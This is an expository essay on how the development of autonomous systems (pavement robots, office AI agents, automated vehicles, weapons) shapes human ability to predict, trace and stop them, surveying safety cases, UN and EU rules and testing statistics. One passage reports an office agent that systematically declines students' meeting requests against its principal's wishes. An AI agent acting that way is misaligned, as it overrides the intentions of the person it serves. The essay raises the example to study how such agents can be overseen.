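# How the design and development of autonomous systems shape what humans can understand and control

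## How autonomous systems are developed, and what it means to predict, trace and stop them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions toward a goal without a human directing each step. Robotaxis, warehouse robots, some aircraft software and AI agents are examples. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) distinguishes autonomy from automation by five functions: perceiving the surroundings, building a model of them, choosing among goals, planning actions and managing stored knowledge. A lift or a thermostat needs none of these, since it reads a simple signal and follows a fixed rule. A self-driving car may run through these functions about ten times a second, which is too fast for a human to approve each action.

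A small delivery robot that carries groceries along the pavements of one city district moves at walking pace, uses cameras to find kerbs and people, and crosses roads. When its software finds no safe way forward, it calls for remote assistance, in which a distant employee looks through the cameras and answers a question but does not drive the robot. An office agent is an autonomous system built on a language model that acts through software tools such as email and a calendar. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, books meetings, turns down low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. Only the robot can directly injure someone. But in both cases the person nominally in charge is absent for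 nearly every action, and what that person can still do about those actions depends on choices that engineers made months earlier.

### The stages of development

Development starts with requirements, the written statement of what the system must do and where. They include the operating domain, the conditions (roads, weather, tasks, permissions) for which engineers design the system. The robot's domain might be mapped pavements in daylight, without snow. Suppose the team also requires the robot, as a precaution, to stop whenever it is unsure. A robot that loses track of its position halfway over a crossing will then stop in front of the traffic. Stopping is its fallback, the simpler and supposedly safer behaviour it switches to when something goes wrong, and the remote assistant has to deal with the consequences.

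The next step is to design the architecture, which means deciding which parts the system has, which of them follow written rules and which learn from data, and how they connect. If the stop command passes through the same computer that steers the robot, a freeze in that computer disables both the steering and the stop command. If an engineer saves some work by letting the office agent log in under the employee's own account, nobody can tell afterwards from the mail server whether the employee or the agent sent a message.

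Data and training then determine what each learned component does. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from data or rewards rather than hand-written rules. If a team collects all its footage in summer, nobody will know how the finished robot reacts to umbrellas and bulky coats. During verification, engineers check the system against its written requirements, and someone has to decide what counts as a pass. If every test pedestrian is a standing adult, operators cannot learn from a pass how the system responds to toddlers or people in wheelchairs. Validation is the broader check that those requirements, and the finished system, suit the real use. A company that holds its trial in a quiet suburb will not know how the system behaves in a market-day crowd.

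Decisions about staffing, record-keeping and old software affect human control, though few of them would be discussed in those terms. At release, the company decides how many robots each remote assistant supports. With one assistant for thirty robots instead of three, a robot is more likely to have to wait for help in the middle of the pavement, even if the software is identical. During operation, the company decides how long to keep its records. If it deletes video after 48 hours, nobody can check a complaint that arrives on the third day against the footage. At each update, the company decides whether to keep the old version in runnable form. Without that version, an investigator cannot replay last month's incident on last month's software.

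### The V-model and where it strains

Engineers have long drawn this sequence as a letter V. The left arm descends from requirements for the whole system to requirements for subsystems and then for single components. Engineers build the components at the bottom, then test up the right arm, from components to the whole system, checking each level against the specification at the same height on the left. This helps with control because engineers can trace a failed test to a written requirement and a requirement to its test.

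Sifakis and Harel consider the V-model inapplicable to autonomous systems. Its users must assume that they know the requirements from the start and can divide them among components. This is unrealistic even for ordinary complex systems, because companies often build them by modifying older ones. The V-model can be partly defended because few people use it so literally. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German text on the design of automated vehicles, cites Schäuffele and Zurawka's view that practitioners work in increments and pass through the phases several times. This repetition helps with requirements that nobody could have written at the outset, but much less with learned components.

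An engineer can point to the lines of hand-written code that make a robot yield to pedestrians, but usually can't find an equivalent place in a trained network. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way of writing requirements for machine learning, lists the differences: engineers do not program the behaviour explicitly, performance depends on the distribution of the data, and some failure is inherent because the system has to generalise. The left arm of the V therefore ends in a dataset. A component test then measures performance on a sample of situations, which is weaker than showing that the component conforms to a specification.

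Frequent updates add to the difficulty. Retraining a network to cope with umbrellas may alter its response to prams, and the old test results are then for a version no longer in use. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how two companies organise their work around repeated change. Tesla runs a new network in "shadow mode" in customers' cars, where it makes predictions without controlling the car. More than 200 triggers pick out likely errors, which go into the next round of labelling, retraining and testing. Waymo treats its safety criteria as predictions until release, then checks them against what happens on the road.

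Ullrich and colleagues propose a V-model that engineers go through repeatedly, working on data in every pass. They leave each developer to supply the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. They also note that Tesla gave no further information on how it justifies the step from silent testing to actual driving, which is the step that matters most to anyone judging such a system from outside.

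### Prediction, traceability and intervention

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. Traceability is how well they can follow an action back to the inputs, software version, data and design decisions behind it. Intervention means a human stopping the system, correcting it or taking over from it in time to change the outcome.

A system can be easy to predict, trace or stop without being all three. Suppose the office agent sends a summary to the whole department every Friday at five. Everyone can predict this, but if the designers provided no way to cancel, nobody can stop it when the summary includes someone's salary. The same agent may record every instruction, tool call and model version and still surprise its owner, because a small change in the wording of a message leads to a different action. If the robot has a stop button on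 its lid, a passer-by can halt it, even when no one at the company can explain why it drove at her or predict whether it will do so again.

Intervention depends heavily on timing. A remote assistant who sees the video two seconds late can end an incident but may not prevent it. For agents, Baum and colleagues argue that the difficulty is structural. The head of the research group loses the benefit of delegating if she has to approve each message, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she finds out about harm after it has happened.

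How well a system can be predicted, traced and stopped also depends on who is trying to do it. Developers build and change the system, operators run or supervise it, and affected people encounter it without having chosen to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. A developer can replay the robot's near miss in a simulator, but the remote assistant sees only a few seconds of camera footage, and a blind pedestrian hears only the wheels. Any claim that humans can predict or stop a system should therefore specify which people it means.

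### Meaningful human control

The best-known theory of what such control requires began with weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the non-governmental organisation Article 36. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, then gave it a philosophical basis. They argue that a person can be "in the loop" and still control very little, for example if their whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. They set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, which they adapt from Fischer and Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own acts (roughly, when the mechanism behind the act responds to reasons and is their own).

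Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a counterfactual test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge: if the reasons or the facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have differed accordingly. Their clearest example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and got new pictures right. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A system can therefore get every past case right and still fail completely at tracking. Since many learned components work by probabilities, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that somebody must set a threshold for how much responsiveness is enough.

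The relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator, as when a self-driving car obeys traffic law whatever its passenger would prefer. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over that weapon, and is culpable for that reason. Designers can also meet the condition by changing the street instead of the vehicle, for example by adding a separate lane so that the vehicle avoids encounters with cyclists that it cannot handle.

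Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here, although the group has all the necessary knowledge, because no one person meets both requirements. The same could easily happen with the pavement robot if its engineers know that it misses low obstacles but its operations manager does not. Traceability is narrower and concerns only records, so a system with a complete log is traceable even if no responsible person can interpret the log, but it does not meet the requirement for tracing.

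The office agent shows how hard tracking becomes when actions are small and numerous. In Baum and colleagues' example, it declines meetings all week, each for a decent local reason, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar requester or a marginal topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so it disproportionately declines their requests. The head of the group, who is committed to supervising her students, would reject this pattern if she saw it. Baum and colleagues propose writing down the agent's purposes, permissions, values and conditions for calling a human before it starts, then inspecting whole stretches of its behaviour and revising the document. Much of the work of control then happens before the agent acts. The paper acknowledges that the document only states the principal's intention unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it.

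### Turning the theory into design properties

An engineer cannot build to either condition as it stands. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, offer four properties to aim for:

- The system has an explicit "moral" operating domain, covering where it ought to act as well as where it technically can.
- Humans and machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits, so that driver and car never each treat the other as being in control.
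- A person's responsibility does not exceed her authority over the system, and her authority does not exceed her ability.
- Explicit links connect human decisions with machine actions. Whoever makes a morally weighty design choice knows it at the time, and an investigator can readily find the decisions behind an outcome.

The rule about responsibility is the easiest to check. The robot's remote assistant can answer questions but cannot steer or brake, so a contract that makes her answerable for collisions breaks the rule. A reviewer could establish this by reading the contract and trying the interface. The moral operating domain is much harder to check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that its boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morals, and that whether a system stays within them is not a yes-or-no question.

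More recent work from the same university, Delft, seeks principles for any field. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. It mainly distinguishes proximal control, by people close to the operation such as a driver or remote supervisor, from distal control, by designers, regulators and society at large. Distal updating is a deliberate change, such as a software release or a training course, while proximal updating is learning from experience, by the operator or the machine. Calvert also adds redundancy, a backup for when control fails, which the earlier theory lacked. He counts a machine's learning in use as a way to improve control. This seems too generous, because a robot that keeps learning after release also moves away from the version that engineers verified, and its operators'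 expectations go out of date.

### Whether the concept can be tested

Critics find the idea of meaningful human control too loose to apply. Holland Michel (2026) complains in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that some people take it to imply a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who codes part of a targeting function already exercises a degree of it. The United States has argued that a focus on control would obscure the real challenges, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says meaningful control is far harder for inspectors to detect than a banned chemical weapon, because it is a relation between humans, technology and context rather than a substance.

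Some of the doubts come from inside the theory. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the framework is deliberately vague about whether the responsible person must understand the system's usual behaviour or its inner logic, so that designers can adapt it to their setting. Kozlovski's own worry is that reasons do not always favour one action over the others, which leaves it unclear what a system that tracks them should do. Calvert also admits that the concept still gives practitioners too little explicit guidance.

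Researchers have nonetheless applied the tracking and tracing conditions. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Suryana and colleagues used them in 2025 to analyse interviews with 103 users of Tesla's partially automated driving. They found gaps between what drivers expected and what they got, and places where drivers followed the protocol inconsistently. The method identified specific failures but did not produce a compliance score. Calvert describes a separate model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert control, but the result depends on the judgements behind those ratings. The theory looks more useful for finding where control fails than for certifying that it exists. Predictability, traceability and intervention are less ambitious ideas, and researchers can measure them more directly. They can ask people to forecast a system's behaviour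 and count the errors, give an investigator the logs and see how far back she can trace an action, and press stop and time how long the system takes to halt.

### Kinds of evidence

Whether particular design practices improve any of this is mostly an empirical question, though a mathematical proof can settle some of it for every case that meets its assumptions. Training experiments can show that changing one ingredient changes a model's behaviour, but often in settings simpler than real use. Experiments on people can show whether an alarm or an explanation helps someone step in on time. Accident investigations reconstruct a single chain of decisions in great detail but give little idea of how common such chains are. Data from vehicles and agents in use are better for estimating frequency, but the designs were not randomly assigned, and companies influence what gets counted. Auditors of documents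 and logs can establish what developers recorded, which may differ from what they did. Interviews with engineers can reveal more about what developers did, but they rely on memory and candour.

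## What standards and laws require of developers

Standards and laws mostly require developers to work out how a system could hurt someone, design against those possibilities and keep records that other people can check. They seldom specify which sensor or algorithm to use. For vehicles and robots, the result is often a safety case, which engineers usually draw as a tree with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The British nuclear, offshore and rail industries used safety cases for years before anyone tried to write one for software that learns.

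### From hazard to requirement

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, sets out an eight-stage method that engineers carry out alongside ordinary safety work. The method covers one system at a time, and only the period before release.

The team starts by describing the operating domain, and the level of detail affects which hazards it can find. If the description of an office lists "doors" without their material, nobody will notice that a laser sensor may fail to detect a translucent one. If the description for a shuttle bus lists "people", the analysis may miss the difference between adults and children. But every added detail multiplies the combinations to analyse. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, so some hazards will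 remain unexamined.

Next, the team goes through each point at which the system has to choose, compares the real situation with the system's representation of it, and works out the consequence of each option. In the York example, a robot in an office corridor meets an object and can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop. If the robot has detected the object, going round it is safe, while stopping may block the corridor. If the robot has not detected the object, it cannot choose to go round it, and carrying on leads to a collision. False alarms can also be dangerous. A car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may cause a rear-end collision.

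The team then records each hazardous scenario as a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision, for example "the robot is following its route, a child is standing in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction". Hawkins and colleagues leave out the robot's mistaken belief because it is only a possible cause. This seems right, since the child is in equal danger whether the camera missed her or the planning software ignored a correct detection. A team that recorded only the camera fault could easily forget the planning fault.

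For each hazardous scenario, engineers first write a requirement for the observable behaviour of the whole system. They then divide it into requirements for cameras, software and brakes. At each level, they have to explain why the smaller requirements together achieve the purpose of the larger one, and linking them in a database is not enough to show this.

### A worked fragment for the delivery robot

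Suppose the pavement robot moves at 1.5 metres a second. It needs half a second to detect a person and apply the brakes, and on wet paving it slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It travels 0.75 metres before the brakes act (1.5 × 0.5) and another 0.75 metres while braking (1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5)). If the team wants half a metre to spare, the robot must detect the child from at least 2 metres away.

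The requirement could then read: "While the robot is moving, when a person is standing in its path, the robot shall stop at least half a metre short of that person." The team gives 0.4 seconds of the half-second to the detection software and 0.1 seconds to the stop command. If the camera it buys turns out to be slower than that allows, the team has to find the time elsewhere or lower the robot's speed. The corresponding part of the safety case, with invented figures, might look like this:

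| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Main claim:** the robot stops at least 0.5 m short of a person standing in its path | The four sub-claims below and the braking calculation | The person stands still, and the robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s |
| The detector reports any standing person, toddlers included, from 2 m away within 0.4 s | Results on images that the training team never saw | The images resemble the district's pavements in every season |
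| The stop command reaches the brakes within 0.1 s | Timing measurements with the computer under full load | Later updates do not slow the computer |
| The brakes stop a fully loaded robot within 0.75 m on wet paving | Track tests | Maintenance keeps brakes and tyres in the condition tested |
| The robot slows to 0.5 m/s when dirt partly covers a camera | Tests with deliberately soiled lenses | The self-check also recognises kinds of dirt that nobody tried |

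The last sub-claim is an example of what Hawkins and colleagues call a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions for a system in a weakened state. At 0.5 metres a second, the robot needs to see less than a metre ahead.

The assumptions deserve at least as much attention as the evidence. If the child runs towards the robot at 2 metres a second, she covers 3 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop. The detector would then need a range of 5 metres instead of 2, and the robot could hit her even if all the evidence in the table were sound. Several other assumptions depend on people who may never read the safety case, such as a maintenance contractor or the programmer of next year's update.

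SACE has two further features that an ordinary argument of this kind might lack. It includes a separate argument about what happens outside the operating domain, for example when it starts to snow halfway through a delivery. It also marks points in the tree where the team must justify its confidence in an assumption, such as that the hazard list is complete.

The method does not define "safe enough". Hawkins and colleagues take a definition as given and describe how hard it is to find one. When the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority.

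### Learned components and other standards

The claim about the detector is the hardest one in the table to support, because engineers cannot tell from its code how the detector will behave. For this claim, Hawkins and colleagues refer developers to a companion guide, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), which explains how to turn the requirement on the component into requirements that a machine-learning team can work with. Some concern performance, such as the share of toddlers detected at 2 metres, and others concern robustness, such as how far that share may fall in rain or at dusk.

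AMLAS also extends the safety case to the data. The team must argue that its images are relevant to the place of use, complete enough to cover the conditions there, accurately labelled and suitably balanced. It then justifies its choice of model, verifies the trained model on data withheld from the developers, and checks that the model still performs as required once installed in the robot. An assessor who reads this argument can ask, for example, why there are so few pictures of children in raincoats, which is more useful than asking whether the detector is accurate.

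The American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600 in 2020. While SACE gives developers a process and patterns of argument, UL 4600 is closer to a long list of what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address, including many pitfalls that a team might overlook. It also requires independent assessment, and measurements during use that can reveal when a claim in the safety case is false. For the robot, one such measurement could be the number of times it stops less than half a metre from someone.

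None of these documents provides much evidence that following it prevents accidents. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a British professional network, was unusually frank that it had derived its assurance objectives for autonomous systems mainly from theory, and that nobody had yet applied them across an entire autonomous system. It deliberately used words such as "appropriate" so that the objectives would fit any industry, and left users to justify their interpretation. This flexibility helps careful developers, but it also makes it easier for others to do as little as possible.

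### The criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She says engineers find more faults when they try to show that a system is unsafe, which is the purpose of traditional hazard analysis. She also complains that advocates of safety cases had produced little empirical evidence that the method works.

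The standard example of a poor safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the fleet a few years earlier. When it handed over the work, it had left roughly 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years.

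One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail in this way, and the Nimrod's safety case was written decades after the aircraft entered service, when finding a serious fault would have been especially inconvenient. But teams building new systems can also be tempted to avoid finding faults. SACE gives engineers the claim "the system is sufficiently safe to operate" before they have done any analysis, and they fill in the name of their system. It also requires them to put considerable effort into analysing how the system's decisions could cause harm, which is close to what Leveson wants. If they do this honestly, they may find that they cannot support the claim, so a team close to launch may prefer to list fewer hazards.

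Defenders usually reply that someone independent should examine the argument. This is a good idea, but the reviewer needs enough time, access to the underlying evidence and no stake in the answer. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser, QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without examining it properly. In SACE, independent review is only one suggested way to validate the list of hazards, and a team may choose additional analysis instead.

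Another reply is to put the objections into the safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). Engineers list reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and gain confidence only by eliminating them. A defeater can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or accept the evidence but deny that the claim follows from it. For the delivery robot, a video of it bumping into a standing man contradicts the main claim. Learning that the "wet" test track had dried by noon casts doubt on the braking evidence. If all the test images date from July, the detector's score may be correct but still be weak evidence of how the detector performs in December.

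Listing objections makes them harder to overlook and lets an assessor see which ones remain open. But the developers still choose which objections to list, and a team that believes its robot is safe may think only of those it can answer. The two replies therefore work best together, with outsiders adding their own objections. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and more accessible, and having people who know the equipment write them.

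### The UN rules on automated driving

These disagreements matter more now that governments have made the safety case central to vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

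According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, an organised set of safety responsibilities and procedures, throughout the life of the automated driving system. They must also show that their test environments are credible. A million simulated kilometres in heavy rain are of little use if the simulator understates how much the rain impairs the cameras. Vehicles must store safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must monitor and report on performance after release.

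According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft of the global text, the safety case must show that no unreasonable risk remains, and whoever prepares it must define the operating domain by geography, road type, weather, lighting and other traffic. Authorities can request demonstrations, audits or additional tests. The stored data must be protected against manipulation and retrievable in standard formats through an electronic interface, and the manufacturer must supply information for interpreting it. An investigator can therefore retrieve the record but may still depend on the manufacturer to interpret it.

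The draft contained no numerical performance limits. It required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", which is a clear aim but does not define what counts as passing a test. UN News reports that automated vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human, which also leaves much to judgement. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a March 2026 meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

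This choice is defensible, because a manufacturer can train a system to do well on a short list of published manoeuvres. But it makes the assessor's job much harder than measuring a conventional car's braking distance. Under the UN rules, the same claim may pass in one country and fail in another where officials have more time or expertise. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative told an earlier meeting her country was writing national rules based on the draft, with more detailed provisions. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

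The rules are also not yet in force in every country whose government welcomed them. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after the vote, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, so it is unlikely to apply to delivery robots on the pavement.

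### Europe's earlier rules and the public road as a test site

Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how it deals with systems whose behaviour regulators cannot fully inspect. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity in algorithms: companies keep them secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read them, and machine learning produces models too complex for even experts to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth source, which is behaviour that emerges only when a machine operates in an open, physical environment. Even a developer who published all the code and training images might not know how the car would behave around a street parade.

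Eriksson finds that regulators deal with uncertainty about autonomous vehicles in several ways. They limit the operating domain, which reduces the number of situations anyone has to understand. They test how the whole vehicle behaves in traffic scenarios instead of examining how each component works. They also extend testing onto public roads and into the period after sale, so testing and use are no longer clearly separate. In his view, approval never resolves the uncertainty, and the authorities keep adjusting both the rules and the technology while the public is the subject of a continuing experiment.

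Much of this also applies to the new UN rules, which include monitoring after release. Regulators could reply that they have little choice. If nobody can list every scenario in advance, some faults will appear only on the road, just as some side effects of a medicine appear only after doctors start to prescribe it. But unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, a cyclist who shares a junction with a robotaxi has not agreed to take part and cannot withdraw. Eriksson's argument is therefore stronger as an objection to how governments distribute the risk than as an objection to monitoring, because without monitoring the same faults would take longer to find.

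The EU also capped registrations of automated vehicles, originally at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the cap for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports. Cars that park themselves move slowly in a small, well-defined area, so it is reasonable to lift the cap for them first. For other uses, the cap limits how many people a hidden fault can affect, but evidence of rare faults also accumulates more slowly with fewer vehicles on the road.

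### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers a much wider range of software, but its main design duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. These duties would probably not apply to Baum and colleagues' office agent while it only books meetings. If the head of the research group also has it rank job applicants, it falls within recruitment, one of the Act's listed high-risk areas. The duties largely don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law.

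Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to keep that documentation up to date. An annex lists the required contents, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, the assumptions behind those choices, the origin of the training data, the test results and an assessment of what human oversight the system needs. The provider of the applicant-ranking agent would have to explain in writing what the agent optimises for. This would help a rejected applicant's lawyer only indirectly, because the provider shows the documentation to authorities and does not have to publish it.

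Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system's operation and follow it after release. For most systems, the article does not list the exact events to record, so an investigator could learn much more from one lawful log than from another.

Article 14 comes closest of the three to requiring that intervention be possible. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to follow it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under another article, organisations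 that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is close to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability.

The Act does not specify how quickly a stop must take effect, or how many decisions one person can reasonably supervise. An agent that sends rejections in batches of two hundred could finish a batch before anyone reaches its stop button, even if the button works. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses, without the independent review that defenders of safety cases consider essential.

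The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. As of December 2026, Articles 11, 12 and 14 have therefore not been enforced, so there is no evidence from enforcement on whether they change what engineers build.

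### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act exempts military systems, and the most specific public design duties for autonomous weapons come from national policy. The January 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgement in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so the phrase does not require a human to approve each shot.

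The engineering duties are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or prompt an operator for further input. Its interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's state and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Developers must verify and validate hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must go through testing again. This retesting rule addresses the problem of a machine drifting from the version engineers verified, and civilian rules would benefit from an equally plain requirement.

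Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the department can waive that review for urgent military need. The directive is an internal policy that a later administration can rewrite, and outsiders see little of the evidence behind any approval.

International rules have advanced more slowly. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block one. Their expert group had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. In November 2026 the states extended the group's work but gave it no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Meanwhile, Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions still obliges the states that joined it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. Each state decides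 how to carry out that review and does not have to publish the result.

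## How much testing can show

Most claims in a safety case depend at some point on test results, but the standards and laws that require those results seldom specify how many tests are enough. To support a claim that a failure is rare, the number can be calculated fairly exactly with basic statistics, and it is often more tests than any developer could realistically run.

### The rule of three

Suppose the pavement robot has an unknown probability p of failing at any one road crossing. If p never changes and each crossing is independent of the others, the chance of completing n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long record without failures is unlikely when p is high, so the usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷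 ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and the denominator is close to −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p.

After 300 crossings without a failure, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the robot's failure rate is at most 1 in 100. To claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 crossings without a failure. If the robot fails once during those crossings, the team needs about 47,000 in total, with no further failures.

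The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a robot with a true failure rate of one in 100 crossings would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular robot is good enough. The calculation also assumes that the test crossings resemble those in real use.

### Deaths on the road

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Covering that distance would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, and they would have to do it without a fatal crash.

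Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a death. By the same rule, its record was compatible with a death rate as high as about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. The cars may have been much safer than human drivers, but they had driven too few miles to show it.

The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record and only supports the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

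| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

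The figures in the last row are for a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, the figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same hundred cars. The death rate for human drivers would also change in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design.

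Robotaxi companies now run much larger fleets, so they need less time to drive enough miles to assess the cars' safety. But they drive most of those miles after release, when passengers and pedestrians already bear the risk.

Peter Bishop of Adelard, a British safety consultancy, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Bishop (2016) pointed out that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. He said that about a million miles would be enough for counting crashes, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), replying in the same thread, added that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often.

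Using crash rates to estimate death rates also requires that self-driving cars' crashes be about as severe as human drivers' crashes. In the RAND figures, there are about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a self-driving car rarely scrapes a parked car but sometimes fails to notice a stationary lorry on a motorway, it could crash half as often as a human driver and kill just as many people. Near misses are even more common than crashes, so evidence accumulates quickly, but relying on them requires showing that fewer near misses mean fewer deaths.

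### Flight software

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, had already reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement that software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. Under the rule of three, they would need about three times as much running time without a single failure.

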